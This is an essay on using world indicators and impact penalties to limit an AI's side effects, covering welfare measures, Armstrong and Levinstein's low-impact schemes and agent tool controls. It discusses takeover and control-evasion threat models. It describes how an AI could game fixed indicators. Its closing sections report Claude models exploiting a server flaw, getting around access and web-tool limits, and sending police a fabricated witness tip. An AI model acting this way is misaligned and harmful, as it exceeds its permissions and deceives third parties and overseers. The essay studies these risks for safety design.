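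Extra consumption is worth less to somebody who already has a lot, so inequality lowers the average.

In an early version of the calculation, which sets the United States at 100%, France reaches 66% on consumption alone and 94% on the full measure. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each add roughly ten percentage points. If an AI eliminated all three advantages but left France's consumption unchanged, the country's welfare would fall from 94% to 66%, a loss of about 30%.

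Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* summarises the later results. Living standards in Western Europe are about 85% of the US level by the full measure and 67% by income. In poorer countries, shorter lives and greater inequality often push welfare below what income would suggest. Across 13 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and welfare is 0.98, but the typical gap between the two measures is still around 35%. A comparison between existing countries also resembles the comparison between breast cancer patients. It shows that rich countries tend to be better places to live, but it does not show what an AI could do to people while GDP stayed level.

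### Lists that go beyond GDP

In 2008 the French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures of progress. It recommended measuring household income and consumption instead of production, along with health, education, work, political voice, social ties, the environment and insecurity. It also recommended measuring present well-being separately from sustainability, because a single number combining them would be as unhelpful as a dial that added a car's speed to the fuel left in its tank.

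In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed independent experts to recommend a limited set of indicators that any country could use. In its *Interim Progress Report* (2025), published in November, the group promised to build on the UN's existing development indicators and on national schemes. The final report, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), came out in May 2026 and proposes a framework of 31 indicators, according to Asianet Newsable. The United Nations (2026) lists informal talks between member states in June on how to take the proposals further. Britain already publishes 59 measures of national well-being every year and updates seven of them quarterly (Office for National Statistics, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, 2026).

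These lists would be a sensible starting point for an AI's designers, because many people have already argued over what belongs on them. But the people who compiled them wanted a small number of figures that governments could understand and try to improve, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of figures that an AI must leave alone. Nobody chose the 31 indicators to guard against an agent that looks for harmful plans that leave them unchanged.

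Combining several measures into one index makes that search easier. The UN's Human Development Index multiplies three scores, for life expectancy, schooling and income, and takes the cube root. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for life expectancy, 0.8 for schooling and 0.8 for income. If its life expectancy falls from 78.5 to 72 years and its average income rises from about $20,000 to $38,700, the life expectancy score drops to 0.8, the income score rises to 0.9, and the index stays at 0.832. An AI that only had to hold the index fixed could therefore lower life expectancy by six and a half years. Requiring it to hold each score fixed would rule this out.

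The index also changes so slowly that a seemingly strict margin may be loose. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. A permitted deviation of 0.005 would let an AI cancel five years of progress at the 2025 rate.

### Three accounts of what welfare is

The designers need some idea of what welfare is before they can judge whether a list of indicators captures it. Philosophers and economists have defended several accounts of welfare, and three of them lead to quite different lists.

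If welfare is getting what you want, the list of indicators should include people's choices, such as what they buy, where they move and how they vote. GDP has some claim to a place on it, since market prices partly reflect what people will pay for. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) objects that markets give more weight to people with more money and that advertising shapes what people want. The second objection is much more serious if an AI is good at persuasion, because it could satisfy everybody's wants by changing them. The designers would therefore have to say whether to count the wants people have now or the ones they would have had without the AI.

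If welfare is how life feels, the indicators should include surveys of happiness, anxiety and satisfaction, which use people's own reports and need no theory of what is good for them. But people often get used to bad conditions and report nearly the same satisfaction as before. An AI could also keep the average score at its baseline by giving pleasant distractions to people who had lost something important.

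Sen, one of the leaders of the French commission, argued for judging welfare by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. He compared someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may eat the same amount, so a calorie indicator would not distinguish them, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Capabilities are generally hard to measure because options that nobody uses barely show up in statistics. Sen's account resembles the case for protecting options with relative reachability or AUP, except that it concerns people's options instead of the AI's.

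| What the AI causes | Satisfied preferences | Felt well-being | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A border closes that nobody wants to cross | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| Workers come to accept half as much free time | Loss by their old wants, none by their new ones | Little or no loss | Loss |
| Savings become worthless, but nobody tries to spend them | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| Everyone grows a little more anxious but lives as before | Loss, if people want to be calm | Loss | Little or none |

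The designers don't have to decide which account is right, because an AI that only has to leave things as they are can have indicators from all three on its list. This is an advantage over an AI that has to maximise welfare, which needs one definition of it. The disagreement matters again when the designers set the weights, because a plan may reduce anxiety while closing off options. They would also need new ways to measure capabilities. For example, they could ask a random sample of people each year to withdraw their savings or apply to leave the country, and record how many succeed.

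### Measuring what AI does to people

Researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on people directly, using far more than 31 figures. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) collects 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks on subjects such as health, learning, money, relationships and law. Some metrics check for helpful behaviour, such as asking questions that guide a student's own reasoning, and others check whether a model avoids harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a user to withdraw from other people. An AI plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation, and another AI judges the model's replies.

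Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. On physical health, they were helpful 72.9% of the time but avoided harm in 34.9% of tests. A designer who tracked only helpfulness would have rated physical health among the better subjects.

How well one kind of metric stands in for the other depends on what is being compared. Models that ranked high for helpfulness also ranked high for avoiding harm, with a correlation of 0.94 across the ten models, but the correlation across the 14 subject areas was 0.39. One kind of metric could therefore be enough for choosing between models, but not for finding the subject areas where a given model does harm.

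ImpactBench scores what a model writes to a simulated user, not effects on real people, so its metrics are surrogates too. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluation should ultimately connect a model's behaviour to real outcomes. The scoring is reasonable but imperfect. The majority of human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, so part of the uncertainty arises because experts disagree about what counts as harm.

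The relationship between a measurement and people's lives can also reverse within a decade. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using estimates of how easily machines could take over the work. With estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation were the less satisfying ones. With estimates from 2023, which account for language models, this relationship weakens or even reverses, because AI now threatens the work of teachers and therapists too. A count of automated jobs would therefore have meant something different for people's lives in each period.

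### Losing influence while the economy looks healthy

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's taxes, labour, military service and purchases. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that dependence fades and institutions have less reason to consider what people want, even though output may keep growing.

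People could lose economic leverage without any change in the usual indicators. In a hypothetical country, GDP is 100 and households earn 60 of it in wages. AI then replaces most workers and wages fall to 20, but the government taxes the AI companies and pays households 40 in benefits. GDP, household income and the poverty rate do not change, but two-thirds of people's income now depends on a policy that they can no longer defend by going on strike or paying less tax. Designers could add the share of household income from wages and the share of government revenue that depends on workers to the indicators, since both would fall sharply in this case.

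Better indicators solve only part of the problem. If thousands of other AIs are already replacing workers, each AI's baseline includes the decline in people's influence, and the AI's own contribution to it is close to zero. This is the same problem as the earlier example of 50 AIs that each have a small effect, but spread over a whole economy and several decades.

GDP may also rise too late to serve as a warning. Some researchers use economic growth to judge how quickly powerful AI is arriving. Paul Christiano suggested calling its arrival slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Critics of this measure reply that faster growth and an irreversible loss of control would both result from more capable AI, and growth need not come first. Speeding up the whole economy requires building factories, testing products and competing with established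 firms. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but could still be worth the money to a political faction. A government might also keep its best AI secret, in which case the economy would hardly benefit.

The critics point to European colonialism as a precedent for control shifting before world output accelerates. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing rapidly until around 1850. Growth in some of the conquering countries had already accelerated, however. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. An indicator for each leading country would probably have given an earlier warning than the world total, and the critics agree that national figures or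 the share prices of AI companies would be better. They claim only that loss of control and growth are loosely connected, not that loss of control must come first.

This delay matters less for the indicator proposal than for someone who waits for published statistics, because the AI's penalty depends on its forecasts. If a plan would give the AI irreversible control in year three and speed up growth in year eight, a forecast through year ten would include the faster growth. But the constraint also gives the AI a reason to prevent the speedup. Once in control, it could keep the economy growing at the baseline rate indefinitely, and its control would never show up in GDP.

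### Indicators as alarms for power

Defenders can reply that much of this criticism misunderstands the proposal. In Armstrong's scheme, the temperature of Venus serves only as an alarm for side effects, and nobody's welfare depends on it. Criticising it for failing to measure welfare would be like criticising a smoke detector for failing to measure how well the people in a house are living.

The reply is correct, and it replaces Prentice's condition with a different one: every plan that would do serious harm must change at least one indicator enough to raise the penalty R above 1/μ, at which point doing nothing is the better choice. This condition can hold even if some small effects on welfare don't show up in any indicator. Choosing the indicators therefore doesn't require deciding what makes a life good, and the three accounts of welfare are no longer relevant.

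The new condition is plausible for a violent or rapid takeover, because such a plan needs computers, energy, money and the cooperation or defeat of many people, and a varied list of indicators covers most of these. It is much less plausible for harm that takes little power. Prescribing a pill takes no power, yet if 80,000 people took a drug as harmful as those in CAST, about 3,900 more of them would die within ten months. In a country with 1,000,000 deaths a year, those deaths would fit within a margin of half a percent, which allows 5,000. Gradual disempowerment is an intermediate case, since it involves a great deal of power but no sudden use of it.

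So a list of only alarms could protect people from conquest but leave them exposed to ordinary accidents. Designers who want protection from both need some indicators that track welfare, and those indicators must meet something like Prentice's condition. For the pill, designers could count deaths by cause. In CAST, deaths from irregular heartbeats rose from 16 to 43, which would be noticeable among heart patients but not in a national total.

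### Harms that are already in the baseline

Keeping indicators on the course they would take without AI also preserves whatever is wrong with that course. O'Neill and colleagues cite research findings that billions of people can't meet their essential needs and that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change and water use.

The constraint blocks improvements that depend on the AI. It can also prevent accidental benefits, such as higher wages in a poor region where the AI's project happens to create work. People who are badly off lose the most from this, because they have the most to gain from change. People can still improve things themselves, since the baseline includes whatever they would have done anyway.

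Thresholds would allow improvements that fixed indicators would penalize. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to aim for enough instead of the maximum, using Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets minimum levels for needs such as health and education and upper limits on environmental damage. All the thresholds have to be met at once, so a gain in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another. In their hypothetical scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases the pressure on land while increasing water use and climate change. If the indicators were held fixed, all these changes would count against the AI, whereas thresholds would penalize only shortfalls and excessive damage.

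Thresholds also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which direction is bad for each indicator, and for electricity use or a stock index there may be no answer. A sudden boom could be the clearest sign of a takeover, and a rule that penalised only declines would not penalise it. An AI could also let people who are comfortable sink to the minimum. If the threshold for literacy were 90%, a country's literacy rate could fall from 99% to 90% without penalty. It seems better to use one-sided limits, set close to the baseline, for the indicators that track welfare, and to hold those that serve as warning signs steady in both directions.

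### Who bears the change

A national total can stay exactly at baseline even if it counts different people. Suppose a country has 1,000 districts with 1,000 deaths a year each. An AI moves polluting factories from half the districts to the other half, so that yearly deaths rise by 50 in each district that receives factories and fall by 50 in each district that loses them. The national total is still 1,000,000, but 25,000 people die each year in place of 25,000 others.

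The designers can catch this if they list every district separately. Deaths in one district vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so a rise of 50 wouldn't be very surprising. Across all 1,000 districts, though, the two forecasts are easy to tell apart, because the total variation distance between them is almost exactly 1. This is a strong argument for detailed indicators and for a penalty that sums the differences across cells.

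Breaking an indicator down by group reveals harm only if the groups separate the people harmed from the people helped. If the AI's project harmed people with asthma and helped people with heart disease by the same amount in every district, the district totals would not change. The designers would also need figures by illness, and perhaps by income, age, occupation and ethnic group. They can't list every possible division, and the groups that official statistics overlook may be the ones least able to complain.

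Inequality figures can also miss changes in welfare. An AI could ruin 10,000 rich families and enrich 10,000 poor ones so that each income group stayed the same size and received the same share of income. No measure of inequality would change, although the ruined families would be much worse off. Detecting this harm would require tracking named individuals over time, which would take extensive surveillance.

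*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which a treatment worsens nobody's surrogate (the measurement used in place of the real outcome), and improving the surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment still harms some people. It shows that this can happen even when the paradox doesn't appear in the average results. Similarly, an AI's project could leave every person's income and medical test results at baseline and still make some people ill, for example through a chemical that the tests don't measure.

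## How such an AI could still do useful work

A cure for cancer has to change the world to be useful. If it works, fewer people die, the population grows and hospitals lose income from treating the disease. In this example, the cure prevents 20,000 of 1,100,000 yearly deaths, so the AI can release it only if the constraint on deaths allows a deviation of about 1.8%. A constraint that loose would also allow a plan that killed 20,000 people.

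To resolve this dilemma, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers try to exempt the benefit they want from the penalty and keep the penalty for everything else. Designers can't list every harm they fear, but they often know quite precisely what benefit they want.

### Lowering the penalty until the AI acts

The simplest method is to make no exception. The operators start with a penalty weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in small steps until the AI does something useful.

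This works only if some value of μ makes the AI choose the useful plan. Suppose that plan has task score u₁ and impact R₁, and a dangerous plan has a higher score u₂ and a higher impact R₂. The AI prefers the useful plan to doing nothing when μ is below u₁/R₁, and prefers it to the dangerous plan when μ is above (u₂ − u₁)/(R₂ − R₁). Both can be true only if

u₁/R₁ > u₂/R₂

The useful plan has to have a higher task score per unit of impact than the sweeping one. In the earlier example with electricity use and a stock index, the ratios were 40 for the modest plan and 2.4 for the sweeping one, which left a wide safe range.

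Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that real tasks will be so convenient. News that the AI had done anything might spread and affect AI development, economic policy and philosophy. If the AI can foresee these effects, even its most modest useful action has a large impact. Suppose publicity raises the modest plan's impact from 0.02 to 0.42 and the sweeping plan's from 0.42 to 0.50. The ratios are now 1.9 and 2.0. The AI does nothing while μ is above 2 and chooses the sweeping plan once μ drops below 2, so the safe range is empty.

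The operators could also skip over the safe range of μ, even if one exists. If the range ran only from 2.4 to 2.5, lowering μ by 5% at a time could take it from 2.51 to 2.38. Smaller steps would help, but the operators can't tell from an idle AI whether its first action will be useful or disastrous. To calculate the safe range beforehand, they would already have to know the dangerous plans.

### Leaving the AI's message out of the penalty

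Suppose the AI's job is to send a message O, such as the recipe for a drug. If the AI is off, a backup device sends a random message instead, so there is a tiny chance that the same recipe appears without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein then change the penalty to

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The penalty now compares a world where the AI sent the recipe with one where the device produced it by chance. Deaths fall by 20,000 in both, so the AI isn't penalized for the drop and wouldn't avoid any penalty by offsetting it. If the AI also copied itself onto a hospital's computers, that would happen only in the first world, so the penalty would apply.

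However, the method does not restrict the message's content. A recipe for a drug that slowly poisons patients does the same damage whoever sends it, and so does a letter that persuades its reader to give the AI more power. The method blocks the AI's other ways of influencing the world, but Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous.

Long messages also make the no-AI world a poor standard of safety. A device choosing at random from 30 characters would produce a particular 1,000-character recipe with a probability of about 10^−1477. If the device did send that recipe, it is far more likely that some other advanced AI had taken it over, so the no-AI world in the comparison would probably contain another powerful AI. Designers could avoid this by having the AI choose from a short menu of messages.

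### Allowing success that could have been luck

Armstrong and Levinstein next replace the random device with something that writes sensible messages, such as a person or a chatbot, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI is on. By itself, this change would motivate the AI to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. They therefore apply the exception to a later announcement that the advice was good, rather than to the message.

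In one example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, the stock is chosen at random instead. Announcement A comes later if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others. Without the AI, the probability of A is 1/1,000. The penalty compares only worlds in which A happens, so the AI can make A much more likely. But a world where its advice succeeded has to resemble one where the random choice happened to be the best.

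To apply this to the cure, we can suppose that exactly one of 1,000 known compounds works and that the AI finds it with probability 0.9.

| | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the compound that works | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Deaths in year ten if it works | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Deaths in year ten if it doesn't | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |

The ordinary penalty would be very large because the total variation distance between the two forecasts is about 0.9. Among worlds with a successful cure, the distance is 0.

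Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could fake it. Using it as a condition is much safer because, without the AI, the announcement nearly always follows a real success. A world with a forged announcement and no cure would therefore look unusual and incur a penalty.

That safeguard fails if success by luck is rarer than a mistaken announcement. Suppose people announce a cure by mistake once in 10,000 trials. If luck produces a real cure once in 1,000 trials, 91% of announcements without the AI are true. If the cure is one molecule among a trillion, almost all announcements without the AI are false, and the AI would have to match a world where the drug doesn't work. This supports Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that success without the AI should not be too unlikely. The method therefore suits an AI that picks the best option from a manageable list,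 but not one that invents something nobody could have found by chance.

The penalty also doesn't cover worlds where nobody announces a success. An AI could avoid the penalty with a plan that does damage only after its advice fails. Designers could fix this by making a second comparison among the worlds without an announcement.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

Splitting a task between two AIs could allow a much larger effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet would be an enormous impact. They instead ask one AI, Alice, for the x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate.

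Alice's goal counts only worlds in which Bob is off, even if she is almost certain that he is on. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

Bob's coordinate might be right by luck, but the chance is too small to matter. If there are 1,000 possible settings for each coordinate, Alice's correct answer raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in 1,000. With μ at 1, that lowers her score by only about 0.001, while the task itself is worth 1. She also has no reason to escape or to hide something dangerous in her answer, because either would count as impact in the worlds she cares about.

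But Alice plans for a world in which the asteroid hits, so she gives little weight to anything that would happen after the collision. One commenter imagined an AI that funds extra computers with a Ponzi scheme, selling only to people who won't withdraw their money before the asteroid is due. When the laser works, those people lose their savings. The trick is safer for tasks whose failure leaves the world normal. For example, two AIs could each design half of a cancer drug that is useless without the other half. But neither AI's penalty would cover the complete drug, so someone else would have to check whether the combined drug was poisonous.

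The method also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching him work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to make her behaviour undefined. They consider having each AI form general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", while assuming that the other is off. A second program would then apply those concepts in the real world. But an AI that assumes the other is off would also count the rule "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" as low impact.

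People would reject this rule as artificial, but it is hard to define "artificial" for a machine. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so observation alone can't show which word describes emeralds better. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude concepts like grue.

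### Which consequences of a cure should count

An AI that cures cancer should let people notice that they feel healthier, and it shouldn't prevent the resulting fall in hospital income. But it should not release a cure that copies itself and spreads through other living things. If designers exempt every effect of the cure from the constraint, they also allow this copying and spreading.

Yudkowsky considered whether a rule could distinguish these consequences without referring to what people value. Most ways of curing cancer lead people to notice that it has been cured, while only a few involve a cure that spreads. Designers might therefore examine 100 ways of curing cancer and exempt every consequence that at least 90 of them share.

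Common consequences can still be unwelcome. If 90 of the 100 cures caused nausea, the rule would exempt nausea even if the AI could easily avoid it. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people would want an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant to prevent a radioactive leak, not just keep the leak to a typical size. The result also depends on which 100 methods the designers examine. A very capable AI might know more strange methods than ordinary ones, so its typical cure might be one that spreads.

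Drawing the line therefore seems to require some judgement about what people value, but not a complete theory of value. For the cure, designers could list deaths by cause and exempt only a fall in deaths from this cancer. The AI would still incur a penalty for killing 20,000 other people. Designers would also have to exempt lower hospital income, a larger population and a later rise in deaths from other causes, since the people the cure saves will eventually die of something else. The list of exemptions is much shorter than a list of all possible harms, though designers could easily forget an item.

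### Asking which features may change

An AI could help complete such a list by asking questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method that limits the number of questions. The method applies to factored decision problems, in which separate features describe the state of the world, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean.

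The AI sorts the features into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, which the user may or may not mind it changing. It treats unknown features as locked until the user tells it whether it may change them. It then looks for the best plan that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The next two fastest each require moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest requires only opening the door. The room also contains another box and another door that no sensible route involves, so asking the user about them would waste time.

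An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the relevant features:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that every unknown feature is free, and notes which ones the plan changes.
2. It locks some of those features, finds the best remaining plan and adds any new features that this plan changes.
3. It repeats this for every combination of the features found so far, skipping combinations whose answer it already knows, until no new features appear.

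For the robot, it finds four relevant features, which have 16 combinations, and can skip 11 of them.

A second algorithm, MMRQ-k, chooses which k features to ask about. It is designed for a user who will answer only one query, and it minimises the worst-case regret, meaning how much better a different query of the same size could have turned out. Suppose a safe route takes 10 steps, crossing a carpet would cut this to 4, and moving a box would cut it to 7. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would allow only moving the box, and the regret is 3 steps. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the user would allow only crossing the carpet, and the regret is 6 steps, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

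Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with 36 squares and ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a query with the lowest possible worst-case regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. A simpler method that added features greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few or almost all of the carpets. Their method had its largest advantage over the greedy one when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

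Because the robot never changes a feature without permission, a badly chosen question makes the answer less useful but can't make the robot unsafe. An AI developing a cure could likewise hold every indicator fixed and ask before changing the few that the cure has to affect.

This would be much harder outside a small room. The robot has a perfect model of its surroundings, which an AI in the real world would lack. Almost any real plan would also slightly change thousands of indicators, so under a strict rule the AI might find no permitted plan until it had asked about nearly all of them. The number of combinations can double with each relevant feature, so 30 features could require about a billion plans. Answering yes to "May deaths change?" would also be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it again, but these increase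 the number of possible questions.

### Revising the goal as the AI works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a different kind of interaction, in which people regularly check the state of the world and then change the AI's goal or switch it off.

Supervision alone doesn't guarantee any benefit. In the worst case, the AI gains a trivial amount of something in its goal by destroying a huge amount of something else, so people do best to switch it off immediately. If the AI never wastes resources, people can set its goal to increase the attributes that would currently benefit them most for the resources used, and small changes are then sure to help. People have to review the goal before the AI changes the world too much, so this guarantee also requires a limit on the AI's speed.

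In the paper's model, combining regular reviews with the earlier idea of holding attributes fixed leads to the best possible outcome. At each review, people let the AI trade off only two attributes: the one that currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, and the one that adds the least. All other attributes stay fixed.

We can try this on the earlier content recommender, with advertising revenue (A), engagement (B), diversity (C) and well-being (D).

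| Review | What the AI may trade | A | B | C | D | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | A and D | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | A and B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 3 | C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Holding diversity and well-being fixed throughout gave only 18.32. But the better result requires people to know how much they value every attribute at every review, and it requires the AI not to interfere with the reviews. It also lowers well-being from 8 to 5, and is better overall only because the model treats all four attributes as equally important.

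Regular reviews could mean releasing the cure in one town, checking the indicators and then deciding whether to release it more widely. This would help catch harms that appear quickly, but not a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

### Aiming for a target

An AI could also aim for an acceptable result instead of the highest possible score. SatisfIA's *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. For example, if the target were to prevent 15,000 cancer deaths a year, the AI would gain nothing from trying to prevent more.

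This gives the AI many acceptable plans, but some may still be dangerous. If 50 of 1,000 plans that reach the target are unsafe, choosing one at random carries a 5% risk of picking an unsafe one. SatisfIA raises this problem and therefore also studies general safety criteria for choosing among the plans, including criteria from work on impact penalties.

The AI could, for instance, choose the plan that reaches the target with the smallest change in the indicators. The operators would then have no μ to tune, and the AI would always do the task if it could. This would be a drawback if every plan that reached the target were dangerous, because the AI would still carry out the least disruptive one, whereas an AI with a penalty might do nothing.

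### How developers limit agents in 2026

Developers now limit the side effects of AI agents mainly by controlling individual actions. They restrict which tools an agent can use, require a person's approval for certain steps and block some actions. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) divides tools into four kinds, each with its own rule.

| Kind of tool | Example | Rule |
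|---|---|---|
| Pure calculation | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't use it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Look up a calendar | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a meeting | Read the current entry first |
| Destructive | Send an email or make a payment | Wait for the user's approval |

Sending an email counts as destructive under these rules because the recipient may already have read it, even though nothing disappears from the mailbox. A program can check whether the agent followed the rules by replaying its actions, so no one has to judge what happened in the wider world.

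Such rules are easier to apply than an impact measure, but agents don't reliably follow them. In tests with simulated office tasks, the small language model Qwen3-4B deleted items or sent messages without approval 94 times. Training raised its success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99% and taught it to ask first. But versions that weren't given labels describing each tool's effects learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and asked much less often when using new tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as destructive, but agents don't have to obey the label.

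Controls outside the model are more reliable because they don't depend on how the model tends to behave. Kovalenko and Redchych mention Progent, which gives each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Both still depend on someone knowing what a tool does. A powerful AI could also cause great harm through a long series of permitted steps, such as ordinary purchases and messages, the kind of plan that world indicators are meant to catch.

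### What indicators would have missed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides real cases that are useful for comparing the two approaches. It groups unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies.

| What Claude did | Likely change in a world indicator | Where someone could find it |
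|---|---|---|
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a server | None | The server's records |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | None | The website's inbox or the test logs |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | None, or one missing payment | The data provider's access records |
| Used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool | None | The tool's logs |

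The last two columns are a judgement about what indicators could detect, not findings from the report. These actions would almost certainly not have shown up in figures such as GDP, deaths and electricity use. AUP might have penalised the first action, since running commands on another server gives an AI more ways to achieve other goals.

While generating and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved killing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its test logs 72 days later. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so even a count of the tips detectives followed up would not have changed.

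This is weak evidence against using indicators to protect against a takeover, because Anthropic judged that the actions it found had minimal effects on the world. A single false tip shouldn't set off an alarm meant for catastrophes. But small harms can add up when many copies of a model are running. If a million runs a day each had a one in 10,000 chance of sending a false tip, police would receive 100 a day on average. An indicator that counts tips would show this even if national crime figures did not.

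The case also shows the difference between forbidding certain actions and permitting only certain actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms in general. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the police department's records would have counted as locked until somebody gave permission. Kovalenko and Redchych's rules would probably also have required approval, because the form sends a message to other people.

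Asking for approval at every form would slow down large automated tests, and a tired reviewer might approve a false tip anyway. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.
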